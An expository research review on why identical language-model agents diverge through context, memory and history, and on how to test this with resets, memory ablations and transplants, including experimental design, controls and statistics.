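# Swapping, erasing and resetting the memories of identical language-model agents: do their differences live only in context?

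## Where two copies of the same model can differ

A language-model agent is a program that lets a large language model choose what to do next. The model writes an action as text, software carries it out (sends the message, runs the search, edits the file), and the result goes back to the model as more text. Many agents can run on one model at the same time. They start as copies of each other, but an agent that runs for days or weeks collects its own notes and conversations, and can end up behaving quite differently from the other copies.

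Diverged agents run on the same model but have come to behave differently as their histories separated. Several research groups have observed this, and some have also edited the agents by wiping an agent's recent text (a reset), removing one chosen part of its memory (an ablation), or giving it another agent's memory (a transplant). These edits are easy to make because an agent's memory is mostly text. It is harder to say what they show about where the differences lie, and the answer depends on how an agent works.

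### The parts of an agent

An agent's model consists of its weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that training produced. In the agents discussed here, every copy has the same weights, and they stay the same while the agent runs. The model therefore keeps nothing from one call to the next, and any information the agent has gathered has to be given to it again on the next call.

Two copies of the same model can differ through their context, which is all the text the model reads when it produces its next output. Some of that text is the persona prompt, a fixed instruction about who the agent is and how to behave. Usually a much larger part is conversation history, the record of messages, actions and results in the current session.

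Two copies can also differ in their memory stores, the notes or records that outlast a session and come back into the context later. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026), a study of attacks on personal assistants, describes agents whose memory file becomes part of the instructions sent with every call, so every entry is always in the context. Other agents use retrieval, a search step that fetches only the entries relevant to the current task. An entry that retrieval never fetches has no effect on the output.

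The harness is the software around the model. It assembles the context, runs the tools and saves the memory, and it may also routinely edit the agent's record of its past. In *RSI Arena* (2026), an experiment in which ten agents trained models of their own, the harness replaced an agent's context with a summary whenever it filled up. It also restarted sessions after outages and updates, and the agents went through 57 sessions in all.

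Outside all of this lie the surroundings: files, websites, people, other agents. They affect the model only when something from them enters the context, as a tool result or an incoming message. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents behave differently from run to run, write the whole arrangement as a state

$$S = (G, C, M, \text{Tools}, E)$$

where $G$ is the user's goal, $C$ the conversation history, $M$ the memory or retrieved material, and $E$ the environment. The context is whatever part of this state the harness turns into text for one particular call. Names for the parts vary from paper to paper. Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, for instance, borrow the terms "working memory" and "long-term memory" from psychology, and add a set of actions and a decision loop.

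### One wake-up

Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLife*, ran six agents on the open internet, each with a budget and a memory of its own. When one of these agents wakes up, the sequence is roughly this:

1. A timer, the "heartbeat", starts the agent working. The model itself retains nothing from earlier calls.
2. The harness puts the agent's own files into the context: SOUL and IDENTITY, which describe who the agent is, and POLICY, which describes how it acts.
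3. The harness adds news from outside, such as messages and the state of the agent's wallet.
4. The model produces text. The harness treats the text as an action, carries it out and appends the result, and the model runs again. One possible action is a search of the memory store.
5. Background processes turn the recent activity into records of what the agent did and what came of it. Lessons that recur across episodes go into POLICY, and the agent can rewrite SOUL and IDENTITY.
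6. The next heartbeat loads the new files.

Text the model writes in one session becomes part of what it reads in a later one. Early in the run, a five-minute heartbeat woke one agent, sami, dozens of times a night and used up most of its daily budget. After the researchers lengthened the interval, sami rewrote its SOUL file around the message "To the next self who wakes up: good morning. Start reading here." The instruction is accurate, since later sessions read the file.

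### What follows from fixed weights

A model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every possible next token from the weights and the context, a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, and a routine called the decoder picks a token, usually by a random draw. The chosen token joins the context and the process repeats. With $\theta$ for the weights, $c$ for the context and $y$ for the output, the output is a draw from

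$$p(y \mid \theta, c) = \prod_{n} p(y_n \mid \theta, c, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})$$

Decoding settings also matter, especially temperature, which flattens or sharpens the token probabilities before sampling. These settings have to be the same in any comparison of two copies.

Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example of a customer-service agent with four possible next moves. At temperature 1, the probabilities are 0.637 for looking up the order, 0.202 for escalating the case, 0.142 for asking a question and 0.019 for refusing the request. If two copies with exactly this context each make their own draw, these probabilities imply that they will choose different moves about 53% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the probability of looking up the order rises to 0.869, and the copies' choices differ about 24% of the time.

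Two copies can thus act differently right away without any lasting difference between them, since both drew from the same probabilities. If the probabilities differ while the weights and settings are the same, the contexts must differ. Any other difference in behavior is due to chance, but it can last if an agent records it. The copy that escalated now has an escalation in its conversation history, and may later have a note about it in its memory store. From that point the two contexts differ, and so do the probabilities. A draw that left no text and changed nothing in the surroundings would make no difference to the next session.

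Even without a random draw, at temperature zero, where the decoder always takes the top token, two identical calls sometimes give different text. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that computers round off when they add, so the order of addition affects the last digits of a sum, and that this order depends on how many requests the server processes together. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, those digits can determine which one ranks first. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis from the company Thinking Machines Lab that attributes most of the problem to varying server load. Fixing the seed of the random draw does not remove this variation. The service behind the games in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) accepted a seed without guaranteeing identical text, so a replayed game did not reproduce its transcripts.

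Equal contexts, then, give equal probabilities only up to rounding. This hardly weakens the point, because the rounding depends on what else the server is doing at that moment, not on which copy is running. It would be more serious if a provider quietly sent one copy's requests to a newer version of the model, because the copies would then have different weights. Hydari and Iqbal list routing and model version among the things that a seed cannot control.

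While a model reads, it computes internal activations, which are intermediate values for each token, and servers keep some of these in a key-value cache to save reading the same text again. The model computes this cache from the context, so one copy can't use it to store something its text does not contain. Zhang (2026), in *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?*, compared a model that loaded a saved cache with the same model reading the text afresh. All 24 tokens matched, and their scores differed by at most 0.02. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, removed the cache on six small models and got the same 30 tokens each time. The models were small, but the argument depends on how this kind of model is built, not on its size.

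Zhang notes that each cached value depends on all the text before it. If a harness deleted an early passage but kept the cached values for later words, those values would still carry traces of the passage. An experimenter who edits a context therefore has to run the model on the edited text from scratch.

This argument does not apply to agents that update their own weights as they run. Once two copies have trained on different experiences, their weights differ, and clearing both contexts would not remove that difference.

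### The truism and the open questions

When two copies of an agent have fixed weights, any lasting difference between them must come in through the context, because the programs cannot work any other way. This is close to a truism and needs no experiment to establish, but it settles very little.

An agent might greet one particular colleague every morning while its copies do not. Its notes may contain a line about the greeting or, without such a note, the model may be continuing a conversation history that already contains thirty greetings. The colleague may also be another agent that has a note to write first every morning, in which case the greeting is only a reply. The difference comes through the context in all three cases, but deleting the agent's notes would end the habit only if one of them caused it. If the cause was in the other agent's notes, the morning message would arrive again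 and the agent would presumably reply with the same greeting.

Which part of the context carries a given habit, and how much of the habit it carries, are still empirical questions. What looks like one agent's role may also be contained partly in its surroundings or in other agents' records. This possibility is hard to dismiss in a shared world such as the fifty-agent society in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026), where every agent is part of every other agent's environment.

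### Two cases of divergence

Divergence is easy to produce. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) saw it in thirteen agents that began with identical files on a simulated island. In an early demonstration, *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) placed ten agents on a 50-by-50 grid, all running on Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023. The agents started with no personality or memory and differed only in name and position. At every step, each agent sent a message to the agents within five squares, rewrote a short summary of its situation, and chose a move. The summary was its only stored memory and went into its prompts at the next step.

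Takata and colleagues gave the agents a 93-question personality test before the first step and again after step 100. In the first test, nine agents were classified as INFJ and one as INTJ, and eight of the ten gave identical answers to every question. In the second, there were five types, the most common shared by four agents. These types are weak evidence of difference because several of the test's scales started near 50%, where a few changed answers are enough to flip a letter. The answers themselves are better evidence, and by step 100 even agents of the same type no longer answered identically.

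The test prompt contained the agent's name, its position, its summary and the question, so the differences at step 100 came from these or from chance. Names and positions had produced almost no spread at the start, so the differences probably came from the summaries. But the positions had changed since then, and Takata and colleagues did not blank an agent's summary and ask again. They did run a comparison ten times with no messages between agents, and found fewer types. This is evidence that contact helps to produce the differences, but it does not show what stores them.

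*OpenLife* is a longer and much messier case. Over about twelve weeks, Masumori and colleagues collected the agents' unprompted text, converted it into embeddings (lists of numbers that are close together for similar texts), and computed how cleanly the texts separated by agent. The score was near zero in early April, peaked in mid-May and stayed well above its starting level through June. The researchers point out that the score reflects what the agents wrote about and did, not a stable personality.

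The six agents did not share one model, however. Two ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, two on Gemini 3.1 Pro, one on GPT-5.4 and one on Gemma 4 26B. A rise in a score pooled over all six cannot show that copies with the same weights drifted apart. One might reply that a constant difference in style between the models should have shown up from the first week, and it did not. That counts for something, but the researchers were also changing the system as it ran:

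- In late April they removed default instructions that ruled out independent goals and kept idle agents silent. They described the agents as "artificial life" instead, and relabelled the speakers in the transcripts from Assistant and User to Self and Other.
- They merged each agent's separate sessions into one continuous record.
- From 9 May they kept the agents going with a basic income of 15 dollars a day.
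- They reworked the inputs to the agents' processing, and added new processes, sensors and tools along the way, often at the agents' request.

Removing an instruction to stay quiet could, by itself, have revealed existing differences between the models. Masumori and colleagues call the study observational and say they cannot cleanly separate what emerged from what they reframed. The closest the study comes to comparing copies is with the agents sami and uro, both on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent sami mostly wrote essays and a blog, while uro composed more than a thousand pieces of music. By then the two had different files, histories and contacts, any of which might account for this apparent divergence.

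Both studies also found the agents more alike in public than in private. On the grid, the agents' summaries grew further apart while their messages gathered around a few shared topics. In *OpenLife*, the separation score for the agents' Discord conversations stayed near zero throughout. A plausible reason is that agents in the same conversation read the same messages, so they share much of their context. If so, how different two copies look depends partly on whether one observes them in public or in private.

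Observation alone probably cannot show whether a running agent's habit depends on its notes, its history or its surroundings, because all three change together and affect one another. For example, an agent may send a message because of a note, receive a reply, and record that reply in its notes. To find out which one the habit depends on, someone has to change that one while holding the others fixed.

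## How the tests are designed and scored

Resets and ablations remove text from an agent, while transplants add text from another agent. The two kinds of edit support different conclusions, which are easy to confuse.

### Needed or enough

If an agent stops greeting its colleague after an experimenter erases a note about the greeting, the agent needed that note. A reset supports the same kind of conclusion, but less precisely, because it removes much more text. If a copy that has never greeted anyone starts doing so after receiving the greeter's notes, the notes were enough to produce the habit, at least in that recipient and those surroundings.

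A memory can be enough to sustain a habit even if the habit would continue without it. An agent may have both a note about the greeting and a conversation history full of greetings, and either might keep the habit going. Erasing only the note would then change nothing, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that the note had no influence. A habit can also depend on a memory that isn't enough by itself. A note to "follow the checklist in the shared folder" does little for a recipient that cannot open the folder.

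Researchers who study the inside of language models face the same problem with activation patching, which copies internal activations from one run of a model into another. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), copying activations into a run that lacks the behaviour tests whether they are sufficient for it, while overwriting them in a run that has the behaviour tests whether they are necessary. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, within its mathematical model, that neither result puts a bound on the other, because components can be redundant. If several components can each produce an output, adding any one of them is enough, but removing one may make no difference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends testing whether inserting the component restores the behaviour and whether removing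 it destroys the behaviour, and inserting an unrelated component as a control. The same combination of tests would give good evidence about an agent's notes.

Measuring an agent can also change it, since every test question becomes part of its history. Alisch and colleagues avoided this by testing frozen copies of their agents outside the running world. In *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong*, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2026) searched for cases where agents misuse accurate memories. They also used copies, running the original and the edited version on separate copies of one saved state, and changed only the question or only the memory in each comparison. They confirmed each edit by checking the memory's contents or the system's logs. Asking the agent whether it still remembered a deleted fact would have relied on the behaviour they wanted to test.

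### The transfer index

A transplant may move a recipient only part of the way toward its donor. The transfer index expresses how far:

$$T = \frac{Y_{\text{transplant}} - Y_{\text{own control}}}{Y_{\text{donor's control}} - Y_{\text{own control}}}$$

$Y$ is any behaviour the experimenter can quantify. In a hypothetical example, a recipient normally asks for permission before acting in 20% of tasks, and its donor does so in 80%. If the recipient asks in 50% of tasks after the transplant, its rate has moved 30 of the 60 percentage points towards the donor's, and the index is 0.5.

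Alisch and colleagues used this index, which they call donor-likeness, for transplants inside a running world. They saved the world, continued it once unedited and once with the transplants, and compared the same 20 hours of each continuation. The recipient's score therefore depends on what the donor would have done in those hours without the transplants, not on what it did the week before.

The index becomes useless when the two controls barely differ, because the denominator is close to zero. If the donor in the example asked in 22% of tasks, a chance swing of 4 percentage points in the transplant run would shift the index by 2. Alisch and colleagues leave the index undefined when the controls differ by less than a noise floor. For rates, such as messages per hour, the floor is a quarter of the standard deviation across the 47 agents they left alone. This is fairly permissive, since a change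 of one standard deviation could still move the index by as much as 4.

A value below 0 means that the recipient moved away from the donor. Exchanging persona prompts, for example, gave an average of -0.9 for the wording of the agents' narration, the text they write before acting. A value above 1 means that the recipient overshot the donor, as one did with an index of 4.7 for its message rate. An overshoot might be real, for example if the donor's notes encourage answering everyone and the recipient happens to get more mail, or it might come from a small denominator. In both cases, it can make an average misleading. Three recipients at 0.5 and one at 4.7 average 1.55, which is not close to any of the four values.

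An index near 1 can also mislead if the edit disrupted the agent. Suppose the donor rarely acts, and any long, unfamiliar memory makes a recipient less active. The recipient would then look more like the donor whatever the memory contained. Alisch and colleagues faced a version of this problem because one of their donors had already gone silent, so they also compared the agents' narration. Another check would be to give the recipient a third agent's memory.

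### Crossing persona prompts with memories

A memory transplant leaves the recipient's persona prompt in place. An experimenter can separate the effects of prompt and memory by running all four combinations of two agents' prompts and memories. The rates below, again invented, show how often an agent with each combination asks before acting.

| | A's memory | B's memory |
|---|---:|---:|
| A's persona prompt | 20% | 50% |
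| B's persona prompt | 30% | 80% |

Write $Y_{AB}$ for the rate with A's prompt and B's memory, and so on. Each main effect is the average change from replacing one of the two:

$$\text{memory effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(Y_{AB} - Y_{AA}) + (Y_{BB} - Y_{BA})\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}(30 + 50) = 40$$

$$\text{persona effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(Y_{BA} - Y_{AA}) + (Y_{BB} - Y_{AB})\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}(10 + 30) = 20$$

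The interaction is the difference between the memory's effect under B's prompt and its effect under A's:

$$\text{interaction} = (Y_{BB} - Y_{BA}) - (Y_{AB} - Y_{AA}) = 50 - 30 = 20$$

All three results are in percentage points. B's memory raises the rate under either prompt, but by 20 points more under B's own prompt. Perhaps B's prompt includes an instruction to take past lessons seriously, and B's memory contains a lesson about asking first.

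Because of the interaction, the transfer index depends on the direction of the transplant. Moving B's memory into A gives an index of 0.5. Moving A's memory into B lowers the rate from 80% to 30%, which is 50 of the 60 points separating the agents, or 0.83. The average of the two, 0.67, equals the memory effect divided by the gap between the agents. An experimenter who transplanted in only one direction would get 0.5 or 0.83 and could not tell that the other direction gives a different result.

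The shares for memory and persona need not add up to 1 either. Moving only B's prompt into A gives 0.17, and adding the 0.5 for memory makes 0.67. The interaction accounts for the remaining third. The sum can also exceed 1. In Alisch and colleagues' tests, memory and persona transplants each moved the recipient about 60% of the way. Such a result does not mean that the behaviour is "60% memory".

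Interactions are harder to measure than main effects. If the four rates are independent and equally uncertain, the interaction has twice the standard error of either main effect. For example, *Separating Memory and Workflow Effects in Predicting Individual Answers* (2026) crossed two kinds of memory with two workflows for predicting people's answers and found an interaction of -0.0100, with a 95% interval from -0.0192 to -0.0009. This was one of eight comparisons planned in advance, and the interval adjusted for all eight, from -0.0229 to 0.0025, includes zero.

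An interaction can also result from the scale used to measure it. If B's prompt and B's memory each raise a rate from 20% to 70% on their own, adding the two effects would give 120%. A rate cannot exceed 100%, so the interaction comes out negative even if neither interferes with the other.

The 2 by 2 design separates the persona prompt and the memory as they stand at the moment of the swap, but it doesn't separate their origins. B wrote its memory while following its own persona prompt, so the notes may well paraphrase parts of that prompt. The measured effect of memory may therefore have begun as an effect of persona.

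### Controls

Agents vary from run to run, so an experimenter needs several control runs to know how much change to expect from chance. Another useful control is to give an agent its own memory back, using the same procedure as for a transplant. If exporting and reloading the memory loses the dates or breaks the search index, the agent may change even though it received nothing new. Alisch and colleagues guarded against this by using as their control a saved world that they had exported and reloaded unchanged. They ran that control only once, so it could not show how much an agent varies from run to run. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) replaces the model partway through a series of tasks and compares each result with a related baseline, a "self" run in which the recipient model works from its own record throughout.

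Another useful control is an edit that should not change the answer. Meng and colleagues fuzzed memory systems, automatically generating many variations to find the ones that cause failures. In one variation, they kept the question "Where does Emma live?" and added "Bob prefers skiing" to the memory. Emma's address was still there, so the agent should have found the same evidence and given the same answer. When they removed unrelated changes from the search, it found fewer failures, although the drop was smaller than when they removed other kinds of change. Apparently an irrelevant entry sometimes disturbs an agent's use of its memory. One likely reason is that retrieval returns a limited number of entries, so a new one can push out an old one. An ablation should therefore have a bigger effect than erasing an unrelated note.

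The opposite check is to make a relevant edit and measure behaviours it should not affect. Cloos and colleagues erased every mention of one technique from an agent's files, then ran the edited agent and its intact copy five times on each of four tasks. If performance drops only on the task that uses the technique, general damage to the memory is an unlikely explanation.

Comparing a full memory with an empty one requires a separate control for prompt length, because the comparison alone cannot separate the effect of length from that of content. *mini-psych-agent* (2026) tested agents with several memory configurations on psychological tasks, and prompts ten times as long were associated with task scores 0.40 standard deviations higher. The configurations also differed in content, so this does not prove that length alone helps.

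In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) put eight copies of a model through 30 rounds of paired conversations about a budget. Before and after, the copies took a ten-question personality test unrelated to the budget. Their answers shifted more than those of copies that had the same instructions but no conversations. But copies that wrote alone, with the same planned number of model calls, showed about three quarters of that extra shift. The remaining difference between talking and writing alone was not statistically significant in either of the two budget scenarios (p = 0.14 and 0.39). Without the solo condition, one could easily have credited all of the extra shift to social contact.

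Filler text of the right length may not be neutral. In *Can an LLM dream?*, Zou (2026) studied an agent that went through ten simulated days of conversation and rewrote its text memory every night. In some runs, Zou replaced part of the day's transcript with equally long passages from *Moby-Dick* before the rewrite. After nine nights of one such run, the memory contained no *Moby-Dick* but had 112 notes marking content as corrupted, because the agent had treated the filler as damage. Ordinary notes about an unrelated subject would probably be better filler.

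Finally, the behaviour should be rare when the memory is empty. If a model asks before acting 90% of the time without any notes, erasing or transplanting a note about asking can change little. Zou's conversations contained facts about the user that should change how the agent helps. For example, if a user only ever has about 15 minutes at a time, an agent that had learned this would split the work into short parts, while one with no memory of it would write one long plan. Zou screened these facts in advance and kept only those that the model acted on in fewer than 20% of attempts with an empty memory.

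A screen like this slightly favours facts that happened to score low during screening, so it helps to measure the empty-memory rate again in the experiment itself. Cloos and colleagues ran thirteen agents with blank memory files alongside the thirteen experienced ones. The two groups scored about the same at building the tallest possible tower, so memory gave little benefit that an ablation could remove on that task.

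### Why checkpoints are not independent data

An experimenter can save an agent at ten different times, make the same edit to each copy, and measure the result. The ten measurements are not independent, because the later copies contain most of the notes that the earlier ones had, so an accident in the first week may affect all of them. Treating repeated measurements like these as separate cases is called pseudoreplication. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) applies the term to studies that count a model's repeated responses as if each came from a different participant.

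Alisch and colleagues had ten usable checkpoints when they compared a persona transplant with a memory transplant in one pair of agents. The correlation between successive differences was $r = 0.20$. A standard approximation gives the effective number of measurements:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1 - r}{1 + r} = 10 \times \frac{0.8}{1.2} \approx 6.7$$

Even 6.7 measurements of one pair provide no evidence about other pairs, so the researchers added nineteen more recipients, averaged the checkpoints within each pair, and used the twenty averages as their data. All twenty pairs shared one donor, an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. The result therefore covers a range of recipients but could differ for another donor.

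Agents that talk to each other are not independent either. For groups of size $n$ whose members correlate by $\rho$, *GYROval* (2026) gives the usual correction, the design effect:

$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + \rho(n - 1)$$

Dividing the number of agents by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent agents. Zheng and colleagues found correlations between -0.079 and 0.129 in their groups of eight. At the top of that range, the design effect is about 1.9, so eight agents provide roughly as much information as four independent ones. At the bottom, no information is lost. Since nobody knows the correlation beforehand, Zheng and colleagues count each run as a single data point, however many agents it contains.

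### When a test finds no difference

Counting each run as one data point leaves many experiments with very little data. With three edited runs and three controls, there are 20 ways to divide the six results into two groups of three. An exact permutation test compares the actual division with all the others. Even if every edited run scores above every control, the two-sided test gives p = 2/20 = 0.10, so the experiment cannot reach the usual threshold of 0.05 however large the effect is. Zheng and colleagues had this problem when they switched off part of their agents' memory system, and they call that result exploratory.

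A non-significant result is therefore poor evidence that an erased note did nothing, or that two transplants are equally strong. Equivalence testing is designed for such claims. The experimenter chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and then tests whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. At the usual 5% level, this means checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. The experimenter should choose the margin before seeing the results, because any result will pass if the margin is wide enough.

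In the first pair that Alisch and colleagues studied, the persona and memory transplants ended up 0.020 apart on a scale where 0 is the centre of the ordinary agents and 1 is the donor at its most extreme. The difference was not significant (p = 0.32). Its 90% interval, adjusted for the correlated checkpoints, ran from -0.027 to 0.067, so the two transplants were equivalent within a margin of 0.075 but not within 0.05. The wider margin is about a sixth of the distance that the transplants had moved the agents. Across all twenty pairs, the average difference was 0.037 in favour of memory, which was significant (p = 0.022). The interval, from 0.011 to 0.063, still fits within the wider margin, so the transplants differ in strength but are equivalent by that standard.

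## What resetting the context removes

People use the word "reset" for at least four operations, and each one leaves a different part of the context in place.

| Operation | Conversation history | Memory store |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore the past | Stays, with one more message | Stays |
| Compaction | A summary replaces it | Stays |
| New session | Goes | Stays |
| Full deletion | Goes | Goes |

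An instruction to ignore the past deletes nothing and makes the history slightly longer. The harness in *RSI Arena* compacted an agent's context whenever it filled up. A new session clears the conversation but reloads the agent's notes, and a harness can start one on a schedule, such as every hour. A full deletion leaves only the persona prompt. An agent without a memory store has no notes to reload, so a new session is the same as a full deletion.

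None of these operations touches the surroundings, so files that the agent edited stay edited.

### Asking a model to ignore what came before

The easiest reset is an instruction, and *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) tested whether it works. A scripted user pushed a model toward a wrong answer, then withdrew the pressure in one of several ways. Shnaidman checked whether the model went back to answering as it does without such a history. The seven models were open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. They had 1.5 to 14 billion weights and came out in 2023 and 2024, which makes them small and old by current standards. None had tools or a memory store.

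The questions were multiple-choice, with 500 from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and 500 from MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark that covers many subjects. One wrong option for each question was chosen at random in advance. The user first suggested that this option might be right, then was "pretty sure" of it, then called it "definitely" correct, and asked the question again each time. The user's messages and the model's replies all stayed in the history.

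The main measure is the wrong option's remaining advantage:

$$\Delta = p_{\text{after}}(w) - p_{\text{clean}}(w)$$

Here $w$ is the wrong option, $p_{\text{after}}$ is its probability after the pressure and the attempted reset, and $p_{\text{clean}}$ is its probability when the model sees only the question. Shnaidman calls this difference hysteresis, a term from physics for an effect that outlasts its cause. The probabilities come directly from the model's scores for the option letters, so they contain no sampling noise.

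Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest model, gave the wrong option on MMLU-Pro a probability of 0.09 in the clean context and 0.93 after the pressure. After the user asked it to completely ignore the earlier preference, the probability was still 0.73. Across all models and both benchmarks, the average gap after this instruction was 0.30. All seven models had a clear gap on MMLU-Pro, but four were within 0.06 of zero on TruthfulQA.

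Seven models and two benchmarks make fourteen pairs. The table gives the number of pairs in which each operation restored the clean behaviour.

| What followed the pressure | History | Pairs restored |
|---|---|---:|
| User asks the model to ignore the earlier preference | Kept | 2 of 14 |
| User admits the claim was wrong | Kept | 2 of 14 |
| System message warns about unsupported claims | Kept | 2 of 14 |
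| User asks the model to verify its answer first | Kept | 3 of 14 |
| A neutral summary | Replaced | 11 of 14 |
| A fresh statement of the question and its status | Replaced | 12 of 14 |
| Only the instruction to ignore the past | Removed | 14 of 14 |
| Only the original question | Removed | 14 of 14 |

A pair counted as restored only if five averages were all close to their clean values. Among other things, the gap had to be within 0.025 of zero, and accuracy could fall by at most one percentage point, or five questions out of 500. An operation could help a lot and still fail this test. On TruthfulQA, the simple instruction lowered Qwen2.5-7B's probability for the wrong option from 0.93 to 0.11, close to the 0.10 in the clean context. But accuracy was still 66.6% instead of 70.0%, so the history still changed the model's answers, though it hardly shifted them toward the user's option any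 more. By these limits, the gaps and accuracies that Shnaidman reports allow at most one success for the simple instruction, not two, but the contrast with the lower half of the table holds with either count.

The fourteen successes in the last row were guaranteed, because after the deletion the model reads exactly the prompt that produced the clean baseline and must give the same probabilities. Shnaidman therefore presents deletion as an upper bound. The second-to-last row is a slightly better test, because the model still reads an instruction to ignore earlier preferences, though none remain, and that instruction could have disturbed the answers but did not.

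The summary in this experiment was also unusual. It was a fixed text stating that some options had come up and that no user claim counted as verified evidence, and it never mentioned the wrong option. It contained nothing specific to the pressure, so the three failures probably come from how the new wording affected the models. A summary that a model writes for itself could easily retain details of the pressure.

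In a follow-up on five pairs with large gaps, Shnaidman removed the user's pressure one message at a time. With all the messages in place, the average gap was 0.46. Without the "definitely" message it was 0.41, and without the "pretty sure" message as well it was 0.28. The tentative first suggestion alone therefore sustained about 60% of the gap, which disappeared only when Shnaidman removed that message too.

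Neutral conversations of the same length left a gap of -0.007, so length does not explain the effect. Mentioning the wrong option without arguing for it left a gap of 0.165, about half the gap that the full pressure left.

### Long coding sessions

Coding agents are a more realistic case, because their sessions are long and their harnesses regularly compact the history. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions from users of these agents, containing 169 compactions. The session they studied most closely had 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps.

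At twelve points in this session, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the copy a question such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" They discarded each copy afterward, so the questions never entered the session. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler with the same length and turn structure. A judge model scored from 0 to 3 how closely each answer kept to an AI assistant's usual reserved manner. An assistant that has drifted from this manner might choose Python instead of saying that it has no preferences. The drift is the score after the filler minus the score after the real session.

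Ding and colleagues had 23 models from ten organisations continue this one session. The drift was at least 0.30 in 17 of them. Among the 22 models with results for all twelve points, the drift ranged from -0.15 to 0.83. The transcript came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so most of the models were continuing a conversation that another company's model had written.

The drift built up quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a drift of 0.68 after one step, and Sonnet 4.6 reached the same value by step 25. Text from unrelated sessions shifted the answers about as much as the session's own history did, so the models were apparently responding more to the kind of text in their context than to particular events in it.

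This may be why compaction made so little difference. In the main session, drift went up after a compaction about as often as it went down. Across all 57 sessions, which used Claude Sonnet 5, compaction changed drift by -0.03 on average, within the preset equivalence margin of ±0.08. But the average drift in these sessions was only 0.165, so a compaction that undid almost half of it would still have counted as equivalent. It is safer to conclude only that compaction doesn't reliably return an agent to its initial state. After compaction, the agent still has a summary of its coding work in context, and it goes straight on with more of that work.

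Drift scores also depend on the judge. Five judge models disagreed about whether the average drift across the sessions was above or below zero, but they all found more drift in Claude Haiku and GPT-5.5 than in Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. In the main session, simple counts of hedging phrases, expressions of liking and other text features, which require no judge, showed the same broad shift.

### A reminder can cover up the history

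Ding and colleagues also inserted a short exchange of about 78 tokens before the question. It described the model as an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and gave an example of a correctly formatted command. Scores rose close to the maximum of 3 on nearly all the models, and Sonnet 4.5's were still that high after 20 more turns.

The reminder raised scores by more than reversing the drift would have. Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.47 after the filler and 0.83 after the real session. With the reminder it scored 3.00, about twice its level after the filler. Opus 4.1 had not drifted, with scores of 0.88 and 0.93, but the reminder still raised it to 2.77. A model that has just read that it has no preferences will probably say so when asked about them. The researchers describe the effect as a general reset of the model's manner, not a specific cure for drift.

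This also helps explain why the reminder worked when most of the instructions in *Reset Is Not Recovery* did not. The reminder describes the behaviour that the judge rewards. A request to ignore an earlier preference identifies only what to disregard, and the model still has to find the answer with the misleading text in its context. When Shnaidman left the history in place but added "trusted evidence" taken from the benchmark's own answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 93%. That evidence nearly supplies the answer, but the result shows that added text can outweigh text that is still present.

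Weaker reminders reduce drift less. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) measured how far several models' token probabilities were from GPT-4.1's during simulated customer conversations. The distance eventually levelled off. Restating the user's goal twice lowered the level where it settled, but most of the distance remained. For Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the estimated level fell from 20.4 to 17.6.

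### Conversational inertia

The histories in *Reset Is Not Recovery* contained the model's own wrong answers as well as the user's claims, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. The model's own words may matter a good deal. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents tend to imitate their own earlier actions. Language models are good at continuing a pattern from a few examples, and an agent's history is full of examples of its own behaviour, including its mistakes. An agent in a maze might repeat a move that led nowhere because it has already made that move several times.

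Part of the evidence comes from attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. When producing the tenth token of a reply, for example, the models gave extra weight to tokens near the tenth position in their earlier replies. One would expect this if the models were copying, but attention alone doesn't prove that they were.

The better evidence comes from cutting the history. Wan and colleagues ran three models on eight tasks, including mazes, household chores, online shopping and games. They compared the full history with a moving window of the last six rounds, each made up of an observation and an action. They also tried clipping, which lets the history grow to twelve rounds and then cuts it back to the latest one. In a fourth version, a summary of the deleted rounds stayed in the context. The average scores were:

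| Model | Full history | Last six rounds | Clipped | Clipped, with summary |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 | 67.5 |

On average, every model did worst with its full history. Clipping alone worked at least as well as clipping with a summary, so the benefit seems to come mainly from having less history rather than from what the summary preserved. Clipping also reduced attention to matching positions in earlier replies by 7%. Some individual scores fell with clipping, though. GPT-4o-mini dropped from 62.0 to 54.5 on the household tasks and also did worse at shopping. These models are small by current standards, and larger ones may be less prone to copying themselves.

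Inertia would explain how a habit can persist without any note about it, since an agent with thirty greetings in its history has thirty examples to follow. Clipping the history would remove most of them, but perhaps not the last one. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, a single leftover message was enough to preserve much of an effect.

### When a reset does harm

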